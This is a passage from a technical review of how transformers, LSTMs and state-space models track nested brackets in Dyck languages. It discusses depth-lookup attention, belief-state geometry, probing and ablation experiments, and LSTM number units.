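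The smallest network that generalised well had uniform attention weights, and its values for open and close brackets were similar in size and opposite in sign. The attention head's outputs had a correlation of about 0.99 with depth divided by length. The same pattern appeared on Boolean expressions written with the operator first, where the network has to count how many arguments are still missing, and the size of each operator's value corresponded to the number of arguments it takes.

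A one-layer transformer that tracks depth by averaging cannot reset its count, whereas an LSTM can do so by setting its forget gate to 0. Bhattamishra and colleagues added a symbol to Dyck-1 that cancels everything before it. In a one-layer transformer, this symbol's score and value don't depend on the earlier tokens, so the model cannot subtract their total. At the trained lengths, one-layer transformers got at most 56% of strings right, while two-layer ones got 100%. The two-layer transformers also got over 99% right on longer strings.

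The evidence for the lookup comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues. They trained two-layer transformers with four heads on strings of up to 50 brackets, some with a start symbol and some without, along with LSTMs of about the same size. The networks had to name the exact set of allowed brackets at every position. The table gives the percentage of strings with no mistakes:

| Network | Dyck-2, length 76–100 | Dyck-2, length 102–126 | Dyck-4, length 76–100 | Dyck-4, length 102–126 |
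|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with start symbol | 93.3 | 58.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| Transformer without | 14.5 | about 0 | 42.9 | 9.1 |
| LSTM without | 88.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 60.2 |

In the transformers with a start symbol, the second layer's attention was almost hard, meaning that each token put nearly all its weight on one position. That position held either the latest unclosed bracket or the start symbol. In `([])`, the `]` attended to the `(`, which determines which close bracket can come next. The last bracket of a complete string attended to the start symbol, which works like the bottom of an empty stack. Attention weights must add up to 1, so without a start symbol, the weight has to go to closed brackets when no bracket is open.

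Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how often the attention matched a stack. A string counted as compatible if, for every relevant close bracket, at least one head gave its highest weight to the new stack top. For the transformers with a start symbol, every string was compatible at the trained lengths, and most longer strings were too. Across lengths from 50 to 100, compatibility and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.9 or more.

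High accuracy does not show which mechanism a network uses. The Dyck-2 transformer without a start symbol was almost perfectly accurate at lengths of 40 to 50, within its training range, yet its compatibility was almost zero. One miss makes a whole string incompatible, so some of the pattern may still have been there, but the network evidently did not depend on a complete depth lookup to get those strings right. Even where the pattern is present, an attention map cannot establish that the network causally uses it. Researchers tested for causal use in 2026 by blocking the attention.

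The lookup was also less reliable in deeper strings. For Dyck-2, the accuracy of the transformer with a start symbol fell from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. Yao and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the stack-top pattern becomes less systematic as depth increases. Based on their construction, the reason may be that a network has to learn a separate direction for each depth, and these directions get closer together when depth has no limit. Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted compatibility only against length, and longer strings tend to be deeper, so their measurements do not separate the effects of depth and length on the attention pattern.

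## The case that both networks must represent the same state

After both `([(` and `[[(`, the next token can be an open bracket of either type or `)`. But `)])` completes the first string, while `)]]` completes the second. A network that treated the two beginnings alike would give each ending the same probability after both, so it would be wrong after at least one of them.

This works for any two different stacks, because only one sequence of close brackets empties a given stack. Beginnings that leave the same stack, such as `(` and `[]()(`, allow the same continuations. A correct predictor must therefore sort the beginnings of strings into one class per stack. The argument applies however the predictor works, which makes it the strongest reason to expect recurrent networks and transformers to end up with the same representation.

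Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics, includes a general version of the argument. In this theory, a causal state is a group of all the pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers have arrived at this idea independently several times. If a random process generates the brackets and its choices depend only on the current stack, the causal states are the stacks.

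A closely related term is belief state, meaning a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the complete past does. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define it as a quantity $b_t$, computed from the tokens up to t, such that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

for every bounded function f of the future tokens. Someone who has $b_t$ gains nothing by going back to the string. For brackets, $b_t$ has to determine the whole stack. With 8 bracket types and a depth limit of 10, that means telling apart 1,227,133,513 possible stacks, which takes slightly more than 30 bits.

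### What each network has to keep at one position

For a recurrent network, the argument is a proof that the state after each token must distinguish all 1.2 billion stacks. Hewitt and colleagues use this proof to bound the number of units.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point to a theorem showing that any recurrent network that predicts the next token as well as possible must hold in its state all the information about the past that bears on the entire future. They call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and only hypothesize that the same information must be present at every position across all the layers together.

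The depth-lookup transformer is a counterexample to that hypothesis. Its vectors at the third position of `([(` and `[[(` are identical in every layer, although the stacks differ at the bottom. The token and position are the same in both strings, and the first layer computes a depth of 3 for both. The second layer then attends to the latest open bracket at depth 3, which is the third token itself.

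This does not cause errors later. Suppose `)` and `]` follow. At the fifth position the depth is 1, and the lookup goes back to the first token, which is `(` in one string and `[` in the other. The network then allows the correct close bracket in each case. It did not have to store the difference at positions 3 and 4, because it could still read the first token at position 5.

The final vector at one position only has to determine which tokens may come next. For the same 8 types and depth limit of 10, the possibilities are:

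| Situation | Tokens allowed next | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stack empty | any open bracket, or the end of the string | 1 |
| Type i on top, depth below 10 | any open bracket, or the close bracket of type i | 8 |
| Type i on top, depth 10 | only the close bracket of type i | 8 |

That makes 17 cases, or about 4 bits instead of 30. The earlier layers need somewhat more, since later positions may attend to this one. An open bracket has to make its type and depth available, which takes a little over 6 bits for the 80 combinations. It also has to make its position available so that a lookup can select the latest match. None of this includes the types of the brackets that enclose it.

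The vectors at all visible positions, taken together, do separate the 1.2 billion stacks. The original input string does too, so this version of the claim is true of any transformer that keeps its input, even one that has learned nothing. The argument from legal futures therefore fails for single positions and is trivial for the whole context. Training might still lead a transformer to gather the full stack at each position, but correct prediction doesn't require it.

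Teoh and colleagues make the same point about transformers in general. Since a transformer can use attention to look up past tokens whenever it needs them, training it to predict the next token does not push it to compress the past into one vector. They therefore add a second training task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from only the current one and the next token. They prove that a transformer that does both tasks perfectly has a belief state at every position.

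The depth-lookup transformer fails the added test on the bracket example. Its vectors at position 4 are the same for both strings and the next token is `]` in both, yet its vectors at position 5 differ, so no function of the current vector and the next token could predict them. To pass, the transformer would have to keep the lower brackets in its vectors all along, as a recurrent network does.

Teoh and colleagues report that the added task improved accuracy on benchmarks of world modelling, reasoning and planning, and made the representations more compact. That would be surprising if ordinary training already produced complete belief states. But they argue that the task also gives the network more to learn from in each example, so the gains are only indirect evidence about what ordinary training leaves out.

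### Counting the memory fairly

In theory, a transformer needs far less memory per token than a recurrent network to track bounded nesting. Yao and colleagues report that their two-layer transformer needs on the order of log k numbers per token, while a recurrent network needs on the order of m log k, where k is the number of bracket types and m is the maximum nesting depth. But the transformer's numbers need more bits as strings get longer.

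How large the advantage looks depends on what one counts. Take 8 bracket types, a depth limit of 10 and a string of 1,400 tokens, which is the longest that Yao and colleagues tested on this language. Numbering 1,400 positions takes 11 bits, so let every number in the transformer have 11 bits:

| | LSTM with stack slots | Depth-lookup transformer, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each vector | 80 | about 7 |
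| Bits in each number | 1 | 11 |
| Bits in each vector | 80 | about 77 |
| Vectors kept | 1 | 1,400 |
| Total bits | 80 | about 108,000 |

The transformer's vector has less than a tenth as many numbers as the recurrent network's, but almost as many bits. The comparison is rough because the digits for the bracket type need only one bit each, while the attention scores need more than 20 bits to separate neighbouring positions. Over the whole context, the transformer stores more than a thousand times as much as the recurrent network. At most ten of the 1,400 brackets are open at any moment, so almost all of this storage is for brackets that can no longer affect the answer.

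The two designs also scale differently, with a transformer using less memory per position on deep nesting and a recurrent network using less memory overall on long strings. Doubling the depth limit to 20 doubles the LSTM to 160 units, while the transformer's vectors stay at about seven numbers. Doubling the length of the string doesn't change the LSTM, but it gives the transformer twice as many vectors and adds a bit to each position code.

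In 2021, Yao and colleagues looked for this advantage in trained networks. On strings longer than any in training, a two-layer transformer needed 20 numbers per layer to pass 90% close-bracket accuracy, and a one-layer LSTM needed 40 units. To pass 95%, the transformer needed 30 and the LSTM 50. These thresholds are approximate because they tried sizes only in steps of ten.

These figures are per layer, and the transformer had two layers. Yao and colleagues define total memory per token as including a factor for the number of layers. By that measure, both networks need 40 for 90% accuracy, while for 95% the LSTM needs 50 and the transformer 60. But an LSTM also carries a cell state and a hidden state of equal size, and counting both favors the transformer. The experiment supports a difference in how wide the vectors must be, but it is much weaker evidence about memory more broadly.

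The LSTM has 50 units and the hand-built version has 80, so if the LSTM stores whole stacks, it must pack more than one bit into some of its units.

### Evidence from belief states

A transformer can predict correctly without gathering the full state at one position, so we need experiments to find out whether training makes it do so. The main evidence for convergence comes from networks trained on hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

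Shai and colleagues use a simple example that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and then starts again. Before the first token, each of the three states has probability 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it could be the fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or the random bit, with weight 1/6. The observer should therefore give a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the cycle starting again. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, and the uncertainty is gone. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, the update is

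$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Each list η is a belief state, and one can plot it as a point. The experiments ask whether the arrangement of these points, called the belief geometry, also appears among the network's activations.

For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the points form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this process and took the 64 numbers in its last layer at each position. When they fitted a linear map from these numbers to the true belief states, the mapped points formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the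 map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not produced the fractal.

Mess3 cannot be used to test whether a network represents full belief states or only next-token predictions, because the distances between its next-token probabilities already match those between its belief states. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first helps determine the third. Similarly, the difference between `([(` and `[[(` affects only later predictions, not the next one.

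The transformer represented such pasts differently. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers at a position, not in any single layer. They expected the last layer to lose it, since just before its output the network can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the next token.

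This is the best evidence that transformers represent more at each position than the next token requires. The linear belief geometry results from training, but the task doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without one. The task also requires little memory, because once an observer has worked out where each group of three begins, the last two bits determine the state. In a bracket string, by contrast, the relevant open bracket can be hundreds of tokens back.

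The comparison with recurrent networks came a year later. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and LSTMs on Mess3 and two other processes. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate either of the other two, but each has a compact description in a few continuous numbers, one borrowed from the mathematics of quantum systems and the other from a generalisation of it. (The networks themselves ran on ordinary computers.)

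In both architectures, a linear map from the activations recovered the belief geometry of the compact description. It fitted that geometry better than the best approximation based on the last three tokens, and much better than the same map applied to networks with random weights. Riechers and colleagues conclude that the geometry depends little on architecture and that networks learn it whenever they learn to predict well.

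Their result concerns what information the two networks represent and, to some extent, its form, since the same kind of simple map works for both. It doesn't establish how the networks compute that information, and their methods may well differ. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), attention builds the geometry by moving information between positions within the space of beliefs. A recurrent network instead has to update one belief after another.

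*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the finding to general-purpose language models, including Qwen3.5-9B. The prompts contained only tokens from a hidden Markov model. On held-out tokens, linear probes recovered the hidden Markov model's belief states far better than they recovered random or shuffled ones. For every process except Mess3, the belief state could be estimated more accurately from the activations than from the true next-token probabilities.

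### Why the belief results do not carry over directly to brackets

Someone who has read a bracket string from the start always knows the stack, so their belief state gives that stack a probability of 1 and all others 0. The geometry of the belief states is a set of separate corners, one for each stack, rather than a fractal.

No two of these corners can count as near neighbours. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes each context by a predictive vector, from which one can calculate the probability of any future, and points out that nearby vectors must give similar predictions. But no complete ending can follow both of two different stacks, even if they differ only in their lowest bracket, so their predictions about complete endings don't overlap.

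Each stack has an ending that is impossible for every other stack, so no stack's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. A linear representation of these beliefs, with all 1,227,133,513 corners, would therefore need a vector with almost as many numbers. The transformers of Yao and colleagues passed 95% accuracy with only 30 numbers per layer, so they cannot have contained the belief geometry in the linear form found in the experiments on hidden Markov models.

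Shai and colleagues anticipate this problem. Their experiments used three to five hidden states, and they expect that in realistic cases the belief states would not fit into the network's vectors and would have to be compressed. Stack slots are one such compression, and they preserve every distinction between stacks in 80 units by storing the brackets separately. Another compression could keep the brackets near the top and drop the lower ones, which would cause errors in a recurrent network but not necessarily in a transformer. We cannot predict from these experiments which compression a transformer will learn, because such small processes did not require any.

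### Probing transformers for depth

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) provide evidence from bracket languages themselves in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. They trained transformers with one layer and four heads on Dyck-1 and on shuffles of two, four and six bracket types. The task was to predict, at each position, every token that could come next. They then trained probes to read the depth of each bracket type from the layer's output, using 8,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens, and tested the probes on another 2,000.

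The probes ranged from a linear classifier to six-layer networks, and even the linear probes were highly accurate. To check that the probes were not just memorising their training data, Tiwari and colleagues trained the same probes on randomly reassigned depths, and accuracy was close to chance. They also probed a transformer whose algorithm they knew because they had compiled it from a short program for Dyck-1 instead of training it. The probes recovered depth from that transformer too.

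Accuracy was higher for the shuffles than for Dyck-1, and it rose with the number of bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because each depth changes less often when there are more types. The range of depths may matter too. In a string of 50 tokens with six types, each type gets about eight tokens, so its depth can take only a few values and the probe has fewer possible answers.

To determine which tokens are allowed, these transformers only need to distinguish whether each depth is zero. The probes could recover the exact depth, so the networks contain more information than the next token requires. But counting by averages would also make the exact depth recoverable, because it can be calculated from the position code and depth divided by position. The extra information could be a by-product of the averaging, with no count passing from one position to the next.

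Dyck-1 and its shuffles also cannot test whether a network represents a stack or only its depth, because each stack in these languages holds one type of bracket and is fully described by its depth. A stricter test for convergence would train a transformer on Dyck-2 and probe a single position for the types of the brackets below the top. A recurrent network must pass that test, according to the argument from legal futures, while the depth-lookup transformer would fail it. Tiwari and colleagues stress that their probes do not establish whether the network uses the depths.

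### A recurrent network that follows the transformer's steps

So far, each architecture has had its own method, with slots for recurrent networks and lookups for transformers. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, show that this pairing is not necessary. A state-space model is a recurrent network with a simplified update:

$$h_t = A(x_t) \odot h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

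Here $x_t$ is the layer's input, A sets how much of each old value to keep, and B sets what to add. In an LSTM, the gates can depend on the previous state as well as the input. In a state-space model they depend only on the current input, so a layer cannot use the position of the top of its own stack to select which slot to change. A lower layer has to supply that position.

Sarrof and colleagues use two layers for Dyck-(k,m). The first counts depth as the hand-built LSTM does, with A fixed at 1 and B at +1 or −1. To read the count at limited precision, the layer adds different positive and negative whole numbers to it and checks the sign of each result. For example, subtracting 1, 2 and 3 from a depth of 2 gives a positive number, zero and a negative number. Normalisation, which would otherwise hide the size of the count, does not change these signs.

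The second layer receives each token together with its depth. It has a separate group of units for every depth up to the limit, and each group stores the latest bracket at that depth. When a new bracket arrives, A is 0 for the group at its depth, which erases the old content, and B writes in the new bracket. For all other groups, A is 1 and B is 0, so nothing changes. For this to work, a close bracket has to go to the same group as the bracket it closes, whose depth is one more than the depth after the close bracket. The string `([](` then gives:

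| Token read | Group it goes to | Latest bracket at depth 1 | Latest bracket at depth 2 | Close bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | none | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `(` | `[` | `]` |
| `]` | 2 | `(` | `]` | `)` |
| `(` | 2 | `(` | `(` | `)` |

The stack top is in the deepest group whose latest bracket is an open one. After the third token, the latest bracket in the group for depth 2 is a close bracket, so the top is the `(` at depth 1.

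Like the transformer of Yao and colleagues, this construction calculates the depth, then uses it to find the latest relevant bracket. Sarrof and colleagues point out the similarity and add that the transformer needs a particular position code, while the state-space model does not. A recurrent layer reads tokens in order, so the latest relevant bracket is the last one it wrote.

They also describe their construction as very different from that of Hewitt and colleagues, which simulates a stack. That is clearly true of Hewitt's simple recurrent network, where every stored bracket moves at each step. Hewitt's LSTM is more similar to the state-space model, since both keep one slot per depth and leave the stored brackets in place. The LSTM finds the right slot from the position of the previous top, while the state-space model uses a separate count. When a bracket closes, the LSTM clears its slot,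 whereas the state-space model writes the close bracket over it.

The argument from legal futures still applies to the state-space model. Its second layer contains every unclosed bracket at every step, and the layer's size grows with m log k, the least possible growth for a recurrent network. An error in the count would also persist, as it does in an LSTM. A recurrent network can therefore use the transformer's order of operations, but it cannot leave the lower brackets at their original positions and read them later.

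To test whether such networks can learn the task, Sarrof and colleagues in 2024 trained Mamba, a widely used state-space model, on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens. Two-layer models were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 tokens at every tested width from 20 to 100.

Without a depth limit, Mamba did much worse on longer strings. On Dyck-1, it got every string right at the trained lengths of up to 50, but at most 62.6% at lengths of 51 to 100. The transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues had scored 100% at those longer lengths. With one bracket type and a depth limit of 12, a three-layer Mamba scored 99.85% on strings of 51 to 100, against 1.5% for those transformers. Sarrof and colleagues attribute the contrast to the values in the state, which stay within fixed bounds when depth is limited but can otherwise grow with the string. They did not examine how the trained models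 tracked the brackets, and they leave the search for such stack-free methods in larger language models to future work.

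## Whether trained networks use the depth they encode

Tiwari and colleagues found that a linear probe can read depth from a trained transformer, but the network may not use that depth to predict brackets. To test this, researchers can delete the part of a vector from which a probe reads depth (ablation) or replace it with the same part from another string. If the predictions stay the same, the network was probably not using that part, at least not at that point.

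For brackets, where in the network the change is made matters a great deal. Yao and colleagues' two-layer network, for example, needs depth only until its second layer has used it to find the bracket at the top of the stack. After that, the network needs only that bracket's type to choose the right close bracket.

### Cutting the link to the stack top

In 2026, Sharma and colleagues ran the most direct tests on bracket prediction. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20,10), using vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. These networks reached 98.2% to 100% close-bracket accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart, the measure used for all accuracy figures from this study. Four more networks, with vectors of 64 numbers, learned harder languages with 20 to 40 bracket types and depth limits of 10 to 18.

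A linear probe trained to predict depth from the second layer's output made predictions that had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on strings like those in its training set. The correlation fell to 0.18 when the probe was trained on strings of up to 64 tokens and tested on strings of 128 or more, and to 0.38 when it was trained on strings no deeper than 4 and tested on strings that reached depth 8 or more. The transformer's own accuracy on these longer and deeper strings stayed at 99.4% or higher. A probe for the type of bracket at the top of the stack was always correct on all three sets.

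Depth was easier to read on the harder languages, where the probe accounted for 71% to 89% of its variation, compared with 44% on Dyck-(20,10).

In these four networks, the second layer put over 98% of its attention on the stack top. Sharma and colleagues then masked that one link, which sets its attention weight to zero and leaves the rest of the network as it was. On average, accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Masking a random link cost 0.014, but this is a weak comparison, because a random link carries almost no attention in the first place. A better comparison is with guessing:

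| Language | Attention on the stack top | Accuracy | Accuracy after masking | Guessing among the close brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 98.6% | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 98.3% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.0% | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 98.3% | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without the link, the networks performed at about chance, so they had no other usable source for the type of bracket they had to close. If each position had also received a copy of the stack from the position before it, accuracy should have stayed above chance.

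Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one open bracket in a string, so that the network predicted the wrong partner for it. At the position of that prediction, they then pasted in activations from the unchanged string, one stage of the network at a time. Pasting in the first layer's output restored essentially none of the correct predictions, while pasting in the output of the second layer's attention restored all of them. They acknowledge that the architecture guarantees the full recovery, because nothing after that stage reads any other position. But the failure at the earlier stage shows that the vector at that position had no usable information about which bracket to close until the second layer's attention ran.

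### Removing depth after the lookup

The claim that these networks encode depth without using it is based on a different experiment. Sharma and colleagues removed the depth probe's direction from the network's vectors, and accuracy on the harder languages did not change. They also removed 2, 4 or 8 directions of a probe for distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.015, while removing the same numbers of random directions lowered it by 0.197, 0.301 and 0.485, respectively.

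However, the probes read the output of the second layer, and the ablation took place in that same layer, after the lookup was over. In the hand-built network of Yao and colleagues, the same ablation would erase the cosine and sine of the depth from the second layer's output but leave the type of the retrieved bracket intact, so the network would still pick the right close bracket. It could no longer detect when the depth limit forbids another open bracket, but close-bracket accuracy does not measure that. A network that relied completely on depth to find the top of the stack would therefore pass this test with its score unchanged.

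Random directions probably cause damage because they are likely to disrupt the code for bracket type. Near the end of the network, the vector mainly serves to identify one of 20 or more types. The directions that encode depth or distance can lie mostly outside that code.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* reports the opposite effect from an ablation at the same stage. The network had one layer with four heads and had to identify every token that could come next in a shuffle of several Dyck-1 languages. Removing one direction of a depth probe just before the final output step reduced the share of fully correct strings to nearly zero, though accuracy at single positions fell much less. Removing random directions had no effect.

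The two results are consistent because the tasks require different outputs. In a shuffle, the correct output at every position is the list of bracket types whose depth is above zero, so the output step has to read the depths. In Dyck-(20,10), the output step has to read a bracket type. Neither experiment runs attention again after removing the depth, so neither can show whether a lookup depends on depth.

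Another problem is that removing only one direction can leave the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. Suppose a vector contains the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read the value just as well. The network's accuracy collapses if it was reading the first copy and stays the same if it was reading the second. The information is still there in both cases, so the result does not establish whether the network needs it.

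Jiang trained four-layer networks to label each position of a Dyck-2 string with its depth. Removing the probe's direction from the activations reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe trained on the altered activations was as accurate as the original.

Jiang also has evidence that the choice of layer can determine the result, from two pretrained language models fine-tuned to label depth: the transformer Pythia-160M, with 12 layers, and the state-space model Mamba-130M, with 24. In both, a probe decoded depth most accurately after the last layer. But removing the probe's direction there reduced Mamba's above-chance accuracy by under 1%, while removing it after the twentieth layer reduced it by 46%. For Pythia, the loss was 19% after the last layer and 30% after the eighth. The losses at the more sensitive layers varied between training runs by about 20 percentage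 points, but the difference between Mamba's two layers is large even so. A harmless ablation at the end of a network is therefore weak evidence about whether earlier layers rely on the encoded depth.

### Depth in the queries and keys

One of the tests by Sharma and colleagues intervened directly on the lookup. They identified the parts of the queries and keys that correspond to the directions their probe had found, and removed those parts before the second layer computed its attention. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions reduced attention on the stack top by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89, respectively. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also impaired the lookup substantially.

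This result conflicts with a simple reading of the paper's title, which contrasts decodability with causal use. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the structure that the probes can read. On that view, depth and distance help the network find the bracket but do not otherwise affect which close bracket it predicts.

The experiment still does not show that the network uses depth, because the removed directions almost certainly came from the distance probe. The depth probe has a single output, which gives one direction, so it could not have supplied 8 dimensions, let alone 32. The distance probe maps each vector to 32 numbers and could supply all of them. A bracket's depth is its distance from the root of the tree, but the distance between two brackets also depends on which pairs enclose them both, so removing distance may remove more than depth.

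The paper also reports no comparison with random directions for this test. The test needs one because removing 8 random directions from the second layer's output had nearly halved accuracy. Removing up to 32 of the 64 dimensions from the queries and keys might disrupt any lookup, even one that doesn't use depth. In addition, the probe found its directions in the second layer's output, while the queries and keys come from the first layer's output, where the network may encode depth differently.

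A more precise test would change the depth instead of deleting it. After `([(`, the depth is 3 and the network should predict `)`. If the network finds the bracket to close by its depth, replacing the depth in the query with 2 should make it look up the latest open bracket at depth 2, which is the `[`, and predict `]` instead. No published study appears to have tried this on a trained transformer. For now, there is strong evidence that these networks look up the stack top, but only suggestive evidence that they use depth to find it.

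### Other attention patterns that solve the same task

The networks of Sharma and colleagues had very clear attention patterns, as did some of those that Ebrahimi and colleagues mapped in 2020, but training does not guarantee such patterns. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with two layers and one head on Dyck-(2,4) strings shorter than 28 tokens. All of them predicted at least 97% of the tested close brackets correctly, yet most of their second-layer attention maps did not pick out the stack top.

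The attention maps differed even between networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Wen and colleagues trained 40 networks of each design and compared their maps on one string by adding up the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without. For maps filled with random weights it was 2.85, so the trained networks' maps were not much more alike than random ones.

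Their theory explains how so many patterns can work. It assumes that the first layer's output for each token depends only on the token's type and depth. Write $\mathbf{e}^{\text{open}}_{i,d}$ for the vector of an open bracket of type i that raises the depth to d, and $\mathbf{e}^{\text{close}}_{i,d-1}$ for the vector of the close bracket that brings it back to d − 1. The balance condition is

$$\left(\mathbf{e}^{\text{open}}_{i,d}-\mathbf{e}^{\text{close}}_{i,d-1}\right)^{\top} W_K^{\top}\, W_Q \left(\mathbf{e}^{\text{close}}_{j,a}-\mathbf{e}^{\text{close}}_{l,b}\right)=0$$

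for all bracket types i, j and l and all depths d, a and b. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$ produce the second layer's keys and queries. The left-hand difference is between the two brackets of a matched pair, and the right-hand difference is between two close brackets from which the network might be looking back. The equation requires the gap between the pair's two attention scores to be the same from every close bracket. The ratio of their attention weights is then always the same too, so the network can choose values for the two brackets that cancel each other out wherever it looks from.

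Wen and colleagues prove that a network of this kind must meet the condition to predict optimally at every length, provided that every token's value makes some contribution after normalisation. The proof inserts matched pairs into a string. Suppose the last unclosed bracket is a `(`. However many times we add `[]` after it, the correct close bracket is still `)`. If each `[]` left even a small remainder in the attention output, enough of them would outweigh the `(`, and the network could no longer predict the correct close bracket. The remainder must therefore be exactly zero. For strings of a limited length N, a nearly optimal network can leave a small remainder, but it must shrink in proportion to 1/N. Wen and colleagues also prove that the condition is sufficient, given a suitable choice of first-layer vectors and a large enough feed-forward network.

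Uniform attention satisfies the equation automatically, because all its scores are equal. Here is how a network can use it to process `([](`, with a separate entry in the vector for each combination of type and depth:

| Token | Contribution | Entries that remain |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | +1 to round, depth 1 | round 1 |
| `[` | +1 to square, depth 2 | round 1, square 2 |
| `]` | −1 to square, depth 2 | round 1 |
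| `(` | +1 to round, depth 2 | round 1, round 2 |

Normalisation undoes the averaging, as in Yao and colleagues' network, and the feed-forward network then reads the bracket type at the current depth. Wen and colleagues confirmed that networks with attention fixed to be uniform can learn the language with over 99% accuracy.

This method also depends on depth, which determines the entry for each bracket. But the vector at the last position contains every unclosed bracket, much like the stack slots of an LSTM, whereas the depth lookup retrieves only the top one. Two transformers with the same accuracy can therefore differ in whether one vector holds the whole stack, which in theory is what distinguishes recurrent networks from transformers. The averaging network still recomputes its stack from the visible tokens at every position instead of updating the previous one.

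Masking a single link would not distinguish these methods either, because the averaging network also fails when masking removes the latest unclosed bracket from its total. The networks of Sharma and colleagues are convincing examples of a lookup because the masked link also carried over 98% of the attention. These networks may have learned a lookup because of the size of the language. Dyck-(20,10) has 200 combinations of type and depth, far more than the 64 numbers in a vector, while Dyck-(2,4) has only 8. A network could compress the 200 combinations, but retrieving a single bracket takes much less space.

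Even there, not every network used the lookup. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the training from other random starts, one network reached similar accuracy with specialised attention in its first layer instead of its second. It cannot have been doing the same lookup one layer earlier, because a first-layer attention score depends only on two tokens and their positions, not on the brackets between them, which determine whether an opening bracket is still unclosed. Sharma and colleagues did not determine how this network works.

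They found similar variation in four small transformers trained to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences. Masking the second layer's link between the verb and the subject reduced the accuracy of three networks to chance. The fourth also got the information through its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they masked the link in both layers. Masking the second layer alone would have understated how much this network depended on the subject.

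The balance condition helps predict how well a network generalises, although attention maps alone do not identify the network's method. Wen and colleagues tested their networks on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length. Networks that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate. They then added a training penalty for any change in a network's predictions when matched pairs were added before the string. The penalty made the networks more balanced and more accurate on long strings.

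Attention can also predict how a network generalises without helping it generalise that way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined a large set of transformers that classify Dyck-1 strings. Networks whose attention tracked violations of the nesting rule were more likely to generalise hierarchically, even though causal tests suggested that this attention worked against it.

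### Interventions on recurrent networks

The best-known ablations of single units in a recurrent network tested English sentences rather than brackets. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. To predict the correct verb form in a sentence such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to retain the plural number of "boys" past the singular "car". They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form the higher probability.

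Removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% when the subject was plural and a singular noun came between it and the verb. Removing unit 988 cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural. No other single unit consistently had effects this large. When the verb came straight after the subject, or after one or two adverbs, removing any one unit made little difference, because other units also stored the number of the latest noun.

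The two number units work like a stack slot with room for one item. Between the subject and the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the units keep the stored value past the intervening noun. Lakretz and colleagues also looked for the units that control these gates. They found that a linear model could predict a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree from the network's activity, and they removed the group of units with the largest weights in that model. On most sentences with an intervening noun, this did significantly more damage than removing random groups of the same size.

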